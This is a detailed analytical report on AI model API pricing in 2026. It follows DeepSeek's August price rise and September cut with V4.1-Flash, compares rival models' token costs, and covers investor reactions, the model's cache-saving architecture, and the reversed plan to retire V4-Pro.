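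Token prices also exaggerate the difference in what customers pay. Before the increase, Fable 5's output price was about 180 times Flash's, but a task on Fable 5 cost only about 100 times as much as one on Flash. OpenAI says Luna outperforms Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at nearly 99 per cent less per task. Almost any small model looks cheap beside Fable 5, so this comparison does little to help a developer choose between small models.

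### Price changes after the increase

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August and kept GLM-5.2's prices of $1.40 for uncached input, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output, as Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)とGLM-5.2 (max)* shows. The new model scored 60, compared with 53 for GLM-5.2 in mid-August. Zhipu made this improvement only by fine-tuning the old model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. DeepSeek had also improved V4 by redoing only its post-training, but charged more for the improved model.

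Zhipu also released a small model that month, GLM-5.3-Flash. According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*, it costs $0.15 for uncached input and $0.50 for output, with 80 per cent off cached input. The input price is almost the same as DeepSeek's price for V4-Flash before 17 August, and both prices are below DeepSeek's new off-peak rates. Zhipu may have seen an opportunity in DeepSeek's increase, but it could equally have planned a cheap model months earlier.

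Alibaba planned to charge large users of its Qwen3.8-Max model a share of the revenue they earned from it. Asia Tech Review's *DeepSeek enters a new era of raised ambition and higher prices* mentions the plan in the same issue as DeepSeek's warning, but Alibaba was following Moonshot, which had introduced a similar charge with K3. Unlike a higher token price, a revenue share lets a developer earn money from companies that run its open weights on their own machines.

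American companies cut prices again in September. On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, and GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Luna's input price fell by half and its output price by 58 per cent. Sol's prices were half of GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional prices. OpenAI again credited cheaper inference and better caching, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026). The announcement compares the new models' cost with Anthropic's and does not present the cut as a response to DeepSeek.

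Anthropic priced Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, a 20 per cent cut, and reduced the price of cached input by 60 per cent. These figures come from SnipVote (2026), which offers AI-written summaries of a post by Willison.

The next table applies these prices to two earlier examples, JPMorgan's mix and the long agent job. The cached prices for both versions of Luna assume the 90 per cent discount that Artificial Analysis describes as usual. The totals leave out OpenAI's extra charge for writing to the cache.

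| | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | JPMorgan's mix | Agent job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 | $0.94 | $1.79 |
| V4-Flash peak | $0.014 | $0.44 | $1.32 | $1.89 | $3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.02 | $0.20 | $1.20 | $1.58 | $3.56 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.03 | $0.15 | $0.50 | $0.92 | $3.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.01 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.69 | $1.68 |
| V4-Pro off-peak | $0.022 | $0.66 | $1.98 | $2.84 | $5.46 |
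| V4-Pro peak | $0.044 | $1.32 | $3.96 | $5.68 | $10.91 |
| GLM-5.3 | $0.26 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $8.14 | $32.68 |

DeepSeek's low price for cached input kept it competitive with GLM-5.3-Flash for agent work. GLM-5.3-Flash costs half as much as V4-Flash at peak in JPMorgan's mix, but slightly more for the agent job. GPT-6 Luna costs less in both examples, even compared with DeepSeek's August off-peak rates. At V4-Flash's old prices, the same two jobs cost $0.45 and $0.83, less than they cost with GPT-6 Luna.

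These totals assume that each model needs the same number of tokens. Artificial Analysis's cost per task doesn't make that assumption, but it can't be compared across versions of the index. Artificial Analysis made the tests much harder during the autumn, so V4-Pro's score fell from 53 in August to 36 in September and later to 23, although the model had not changed.

DeepSeek had lost ground to competitors when models were compared within the same version of Artificial Analysis's scoring. In September, Artificial Analysis scored Pro at 36, GPT-5.6 Luna at 38 for $0.18 a task, and GLM-5.3-Flash at 42 for $0.25. In the later version, Pro scored 23 at $1.77 a task, while GLM-5.3-Flash scored 28 at $0.58, about a third of the cost. Much of DeepSeek's lost ground was due to Zhipu's new model, since Pro would still have scored lower at its old prices, though it would have been far cheaper.

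### Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu

Investors reacted before DeepSeek had published any new rates. By about 10:18 on Friday 7 August, the morning after the warning, MiniMax's shares were up 14 per cent and Zhipu's 9.75 per cent in early Hong Kong trading, according to a report by the news agency 财联社 that Eastmoney republished as *DeepSeek拟大幅涨价抬升行业底线 MiniMax入通次日大涨14%* (2026).

One reason the report gives for the rise is the expectation that DeepSeek's increase would let other companies charge more. The brokerage Guotai Haitong, quoted in the report, expected independent developers to benefit most because they depend more on API fees than large technology companies do.

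MiniMax had also just joined Stock Connect, a scheme that lets investors in mainland China buy certain shares in Hong Kong. On its first day in the scheme, Thursday 6 August, mainland investors bought nearly HK$2.7 billion more of its shares than they sold. The price rose as much as 22.8 per cent during the day and closed more than 17 per cent higher. Caixin's *MiniMax Shares Surge After Joining Hong Kong Stock Connect* (2026) attributes Thursday's jump to the scheme.

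DeepSeek's warning also became public on Thursday morning, so the timing of MiniMax's gains doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Zhipu's rise is better evidence that the warning affected share prices, because MiniMax's entry into the scheme gave mainland investors no new access to Zhipu's shares. But Zhipu's shares were volatile. They had risen more than 1,100 per cent by mid-July and then lost 40 per cent in two days after Moonshot released K3, according to Fortune. A gain of nearly 10 per cent in one morning was unremarkable by that standard, and some of it may have been a recovery from July's fall.

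Goldman Sachs had also just raised its forecast for Chinese model developers' combined annualized revenue at the end of 2026 from $10 billion to $13 billion. DeepSeek's warning probably helped both shares, but nobody can say by how much.

### JPMorgan's case for ability over low prices

JPMorgan assessed the new rates in a report dated 16 August, the day before they took effect. According to Wallstreetcn, the bank argued that investors should prefer companies that can charge for the most capable models over those that rely only on low prices. It ranked Chinese models by whether they were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no competitor offered more ability at the same price or less, or the same ability for less money.

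A company can build a business at either end of that frontier, but JPMorgan preferred the more capable end because models were still improving quickly and each improvement created new uses. Coding assistants, for example, had gone from completing lines to working on whole projects. Price cuts on weaker models also did little harm to the leaders. The bank expected competition to intensify at the cheap end and thought only companies with truly lower costs could stay ahead there.

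JPMorgan saw DeepSeek as one of those companies. It took the increase as a sign that DeepSeek had been charging less than it could, and still considered the company the benchmark for low costs in China. This view fits the reported gross margin of 82.9 per cent, which became public ten days later.

The bank raised its price targets for both listed rivals but gave different reasons:

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
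|---|---|---|
| Rating | Overweight (unchanged) | Neutral (unchanged) |
| Old target for December 2026 | HK$1,600 | HK$160 |
| New target | HK$1,800 | HK$260 |
| Change in target | +12.5% | +62.5% |
| Change in revenue forecast for 2026 | at least +6% | none |
| Change in revenue forecasts for 2027–30 | +6% to +10% | +11% to +21% |
| Main reason | A better model, GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek's higher prices and a new video model |

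MiniMax's share price target rose much more than its expected revenue because JPMorgan based the target on profit. The bank valued each company at 20 times its expected profit in 2030, then discounted that value to December 2026 at 15 per cent a year. When margins are thin, a small rise in revenue can raise profit sharply. For example, if a company has revenue of 100 and costs of 85, a price increase that adds 10 to revenue without changing costs raises profit from 15 to 25, or by two-thirds.

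Even so, the new price target for MiniMax was below the HK$311.60 its shares had reached on 6 August. JPMorgan thought M3 led in neither ability nor value, and that MiniMax would have to prove itself with its next model, M3.1. The bank described DeepSeek's increase as breathing room, which could disappear because it depended on a competitor's decision. DeepSeek cut some of its prices the following month.

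JPMorgan's price comparison depends on its assumed token mix, in which 90 per cent of the input comes from the cache. With that mix, GLM-5.3 would have cost about six times as much as V4-Pro at the old prices but costs 1.4 times as much at the new peak rates. For the agent job, where the cache hit rate is 98 per cent, GLM-5.3 still costs three times as much as V4-Pro at peak and six times off-peak. DeepSeek's increase therefore helped rivals much less with long-running agents than JPMorgan's comparison suggests.

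JPMorgan compared only Chinese models when it judged DeepSeek to be the cost benchmark, so it did not include Luna. The Chinese company Zhipu challenged that view with GLM-5.3-Flash, which matches V4-Flash's off-peak cost in JPMorgan's mix.

### Whether the price war had ended

Guotai Haitong wrote that DeepSeek's price increase signalled a faster end to the industry's "blind" low-price competition, and that this signal mattered far more than the size of the increase. Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) calls the increase a break from the prolonged price war among Chinese developers. Chen (2026), in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization*, says leading Chinese companies are turning to higher prices and commercial licences to earn more from their investments.

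There is strong evidence that prices were already rising at the expensive end of the Chinese market before DeepSeek's increase. Zhipu had raised its fees repeatedly, and Moonshot had set a record price for K3. Guotai Haitong listed Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud, Baidu, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot among the companies that had already adjusted their prices that year, and described DeepSeek as following them. DeepSeek therefore joined the trend late, although it is often credited with starting it.

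Guotai Haitong's stronger prediction, that DeepSeek would raise the lowest prices in the market, was partly right for DeepSeek's own models. DeepSeek and some resellers charged more from August, and Alibaba appears to have adopted DeepSeek's peak rates for V4-Flash in October. But other hosts kept selling V4-Flash for far less.

The prediction was wrong for models of similar ability. GLM-5.3-Flash launched at prices below V4-Flash's new off-peak rates for uncached input and output, and OpenAI undercut both in September. Small open-weight models made it even harder to keep prices up. In mid-August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52, one point below V4-Pro, which astonished Willison. It has 27 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Pro, so many more companies have the hardware to host it.

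Companies in both China and the United States charged high prices for their strongest models and competed hard on price for routine work, so the contrast between rising Chinese prices and falling American ones is also too simple. OpenAI charged as much for GPT-6 Astra as Anthropic did for Fable 5, while Zhipu sold GLM-5.3 alongside a much cheaper small model. DeepSeek was unusual because it raised the price of its small model by about as much as that of its large one, just as its rivals were making small models cheaper.

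## The September price cut and the rates since

V4-Flash customers paid the August rates for only 24 days. On Wednesday 9 September DeepSeek told them that a new model, V4.1-Flash, would come out the next day and that Flash prices would fall at noon Beijing time. nickweb (2026) copied the notice to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, in *DeepSeek launching v4.1 flash cheaper and more capable than v4 pro*. V4.1-Flash replaced V4-Flash, and DeepSeek now sends requests for the old model to the new one.

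The yuan prices for September come from 于 (2026), in *DeepSeek宣布V4 Pro四天后下线，一个更便宜的模型将接班*, a report for Phoenix Tech. All prices are per million tokens.

| Flash | Before 17 August | August off-peak | September off-peak | August peak | September peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.0028 (0.02 yuan) | $0.007 (0.05 yuan) | $0.003 (0.02 yuan) | $0.014 (0.1 yuan) | $0.006 (0.04 yuan) |
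| Uncached input | $0.14 (1 yuan) | $0.22 (1.5 yuan) | $0.15 (1 yuan) | $0.44 (3 yuan) | $0.30 (2 yuan) |
| Output | $0.28 (2 yuan) | $0.66 (4.5 yuan) | $0.60 (4 yuan) | $1.32 (9 yuan) | $1.20 (8 yuan) |

In yuan, the off-peak input price went back to its old level. The output price fell by 11 per cent but was still twice what it had been before 17 August. The peak hours did not change.

The input prices also match DeepSeek's June plan, which would have kept the old price off-peak and doubled it at peak. Only output prices are higher than in that plan, at twice the planned rate both at peak and off-peak.

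Before the cut, Pro cost three times as much as Flash. It now costs 7.5 times as much for cached input, 4.5 times for uncached input and 3.4 times for output.

### Where the savings came from

In its launch notice, DeepSeek (2026) attributed the lower prices to a more efficient design and said it was "passing the savings on". The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, explains how the company made the model cheaper to run.

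V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash, but uses 8 billion of them to read a token and 16 billion to write one. V4-Flash used 13 billion for both. Normally a prompt must pass through every layer before the reply can begin, because each layer computes its keys and values from its own intermediate results. DeepSeek divided V4.1-Flash's 40 layers into an encoder and a decoder of 20 layers each. The decoder's layers get their keys and values for the whole text from the encoder's final results, so most of the prompt can skip the decoder. This nearly halves the computation needed to read a prompt. The last 128 tokens still go through the decoder, which needs them for its sliding window. When the model writes, every new token passes through all 40 layers.

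The KV cache takes up a quarter as much fast memory as V4-Flash's, mainly because layers share it. Of the 38 layers that look beyond the sliding window, only four create stored entries. The other 34 reuse entries from an earlier layer. Three of the four are in the encoder and merge every two tokens into one entry, while the fourth, in the decoder, keeps one entry per token:

3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token

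DeepSeek also stores most of the numbers in about four bits instead of eight. An entry then takes about 356 bytes, and the cache takes 890 bytes per token. A history of 100,000 tokens needs about 89 megabytes.

The saving is larger on disk, because DeepSeek no longer keeps sliding windows there. They had taken up nearly half the space for V4's caches, although customers rarely needed them for more than a few minutes. The servers now hold them briefly in ordinary memory. If a customer comes back after a window has been deleted, the model reprocesses the last 128 tokens of the stored text to rebuild an approximate window, which takes much less computation than rebuilding an exact one. DeepSeek found that the approximation made almost no difference to the quality of replies. Removing the windows halves the disk space, and the smaller entries reduce what is left to a quarter, so the caches need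 an eighth of the disk space they did before.

In principle, this also removes the reason for the odd rule in DeepSeek's caching guide that the second question about a long report gets no discount. The model can now resume from stored text without a window saved at that point.

DeepSeek's price cuts roughly follow these savings. The price of uncached input fell by a third, while the number of parameters used to read it fell by 38 per cent. The price of cached input fell by 60 per cent, somewhat less than the reduction in storage. The output price fell least, which makes sense because the model uses 23 per cent more parameters to write a token than V4-Flash did. DeepSeek must have reduced the cost of output in other ways. Smaller caches leave room for more replies at once, and lengthening the history from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the computation needed to write a token by only a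 quarter.

An output token now costs four times as much as an uncached input token, up from three times in August and twice before that. On DeepSeek's earlier models, writing a token took about twice as much server time as reading one. If reading now takes half as much work, one would expect a ratio of about four.

DeepSeek has passed on its savings relative to its August prices. But the August increase had not followed any rise in the work V4-Flash needed per token, and V4.1-Flash's off-peak input price is the same as V4-Flash's before that increase, although V4.1-Flash's input takes less work to process. DeepSeek therefore probably earns a higher margin on V4.1-Flash than it did on V4-Flash before 17 August, unless its hardware has become much more expensive.

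DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens and then did extensive post-training. That work must have been well advanced by 13 August, so the company probably knew when it published the August rates that a cheaper model was close to release.

### How much of the increase remained

The next table applies the new prices to the three earlier examples. The share undone is the September saving divided by the August increase, so 100 per cent would mean a return to the bill before August.

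| Flash | Old bill | August off-peak | September off-peak | Share undone | August peak | September peak | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's mix | $0.45 | $0.94 | $0.78 | 33% | $1.89 | $1.55 | 23% |
| Long agent job | $0.83 | $1.79 | $1.19 | 62% | $3.57 | $2.39 | 43% |
| No cached input | $0.42 | $0.88 | $0.75 | 28% | $1.76 | $1.50 | 19% |

A customer with JPMorgan's mix pays 18 per cent less off-peak than in August but 75 per cent more than before the increase. Output makes up 77 per cent of the new bill, so cheaper input can't lower it much. Customers who pay in yuan pay 20 per cent less than in August and 63 per cent more than before the increase. The figures differ because DeepSeek converts its newer prices at fewer yuan to the dollar.

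The cut helped agents most. In an example from Franzen's VentureBeat report on the launch (2026), an agent rereads 500,000 tokens of stored text in each of 100 requests. That rereading costs $0.15 off-peak, compared with $0.35 in August and $0.14 before that. The low cached price also makes the long agent job cheaper off-peak on V4.1-Flash than on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which came out later in September. Luna is cheaper for JPMorgan's mix.

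The price cut helped Chinese offices less. The Beijing team in the earlier example, which works mostly at peak hours, pays $13.81 a day for V4.1-Flash, compared with $16.76 for V4-Flash in August and $4.45 before the increase. The Californian team pays $7.77.

These comparisons assume that the new model needs as many tokens as the old one, and they don't account for better results. V4.1-Flash is clearly more capable than V4-Flash. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), a post by a company that sells access to models, reports that Artificial Analysis scored V4.1-Flash at 40 in mid-September and V4-Flash at 35. V4-Pro scored 36 that month.

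This matters most to Pro's customers. A program running JPMorgan's mix evenly through the week would cost $0.94 on V4.1-Flash, 30 per cent less than the same work cost on Pro before 17 August. Even the Beijing team would pay only 3 per cent more than it used to pay for Pro. For customers who are happy with the replacement, the September cut reversed all or nearly all of the August increase.

### The plan to withdraw V4-Pro

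DeepSeek at first planned to send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash and bill them at Flash prices, from the new model's release until a V4.1-Pro was ready. Its reason, according to the 9 September notice, was that V4.1-Flash had beaten V4-Pro in performance, cost, speed and time to finish a task. Off-peak, Pro customers would have paid 73 per cent less for JPMorgan's mix and 78 per cent less for the long agent job.

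Many developers objected anyway. On Hacker News, Willison wrote that he would not be keen on the news if he had carefully tested his prompts on Pro, and that providers should avoid swapping models on paying customers, however good the new one is meant to be. Another commenter, who worked on an education department's chatbot for students, said that staff there check each new model for safety, and that about every other upgrade measurably changes how well the chatbot follows instructions to avoid subjects such as sex and drugs.

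Some commenters defended DeepSeek. One, who also worked in education, thought that anyone who needs a model to stay the same should run it on their own or rented machines, because a provider can change a hosted model in many other ways. Another pointed out that each extra version makes traffic less predictable and so more expensive to serve, which matters for a company that competes on price.

That second argument may explain why DeepSeek wanted to drop Pro. The servers have to hold the whole model no matter how few customers use it, and Pro made up only a tiny share of use, at least on OpenCode.

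The plan changed twice in two days:

| Date in September | What DeepSeek told customers | Price of Pro requests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | V4.1-Flash will take over Pro's requests at launch | Flash rates from the launch |
| 10 | The switch will wait until noon on 14 September | Pro rates until the switch, then Flash rates |
| 11 | Pro will stay available after 14 September | Pro rates |

The delay gave customers four days to test the new model. *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)* (lionkor, 2026) reproduces the email announcing it, in which DeepSeek asked customers to report any problems they found when comparing the two models. 于 adds that anyone who did not accept the new billing could stop using the service and ask for a refund.

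The price cut did not settle the complaint. On the afternoon of the launch, 财新网's *DeepSeek发V4.1-Flash取代V4-Pro 价格下调* (2026) summed up developers' view: DeepSeek should not make decisions for its users. The next evening, DeepSeek dropped its plan to end API access to V4 Pro after 14 September, as 第一财经's *DeepSeek：9月14日后将继续提供V4 Pro的API调用服务* (2026) reported at 19:34.

DeepSeek confirms the reversal in its change log. It says it decided to keep Pro "in response to user demand", with billing unchanged, and will announce any further change. The launch notice still describes the abandoned plan, so a developer who reads only that page would expect to pay Flash prices for Pro.

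Pro's rates therefore stayed at their August level, as the price list in IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026) shows. Customers who preferred the cheaper model could still switch to it by changing the model name in their requests, so DeepSeek's decision to keep offering Pro cost them nothing.

DeepSeek retired V4-Flash on the day it released the new model, so customers could keep using V4-Flash only through another host. Yotta Labs, for example, charged $0.33 per million input tokens and $0.99 per million output tokens at all hours, with no discount for cached input.

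The open weights may also do less to hold down the price of V4.1-Flash than they did for V4-Flash. V4.1-Flash's weights are public too, but at about 510 gigabytes they are three times the size of V4-Flash's. Yotta Labs estimates that hosting the model takes a server with eight of Nvidia's data-centre processors, whereas V4-Flash fitted on two. Fewer companies can afford such a server, and those that buy one need more customers to keep it busy.

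### New versions and prices up to December

On 17 October DeepSeek replaced V4.1-Flash with an improved version, V4.1-Flash-1017, at the same prices. It has the same architecture and only the weights are new, according to vLLM's instructions for running *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

DeepSeek reported the scores below, which come from its change log and from Yotta Labs' copy of its launch table. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench test agent work. Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge, and DeepSeek ran it without tools.

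| | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | V4.1-Flash-1017 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 54.4 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 62.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 7.0 | 31.2 | 42.3 | 12.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.8 | 36.8 | 42.6 | 42.7 |

The September version was far ahead of Pro at agent work but behind it on expert knowledge, so DeepSeek's claim that it had surpassed Pro was too broad. Customers who used Pro to answer hard factual questions had a good reason to want Pro back. The October version closed nearly all of the gap in expert knowledge, and its output price was less than a third of Pro's.

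DeepSeek also reported that the October version writes shorter replies and finishes tasks sooner, but gave no figures. Shorter replies lower a customer's bill even if rates stay the same. If replies became 10 per cent shorter, JPMorgan's mix would cost about 8 per cent less.

DeepSeek next added new services, which did not change the price of a token. In October it opened its own search engine to developers, and on 13 November it added web search, file reading and speech recognition to the API.

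By mid-November, the change log listed neither a further change to token prices nor V4.1-Pro, the planned successor to V4-Pro. When DeepSeek announced in early December that Huawei's chips were handling live traffic, the model running on them was still V4.1-Flash. Nothing suggests that token prices had changed again by then, so V4.1-Flash was probably still at its September rates and V4-Pro at its 17 August rates, apart from the weekend and holiday discounts.
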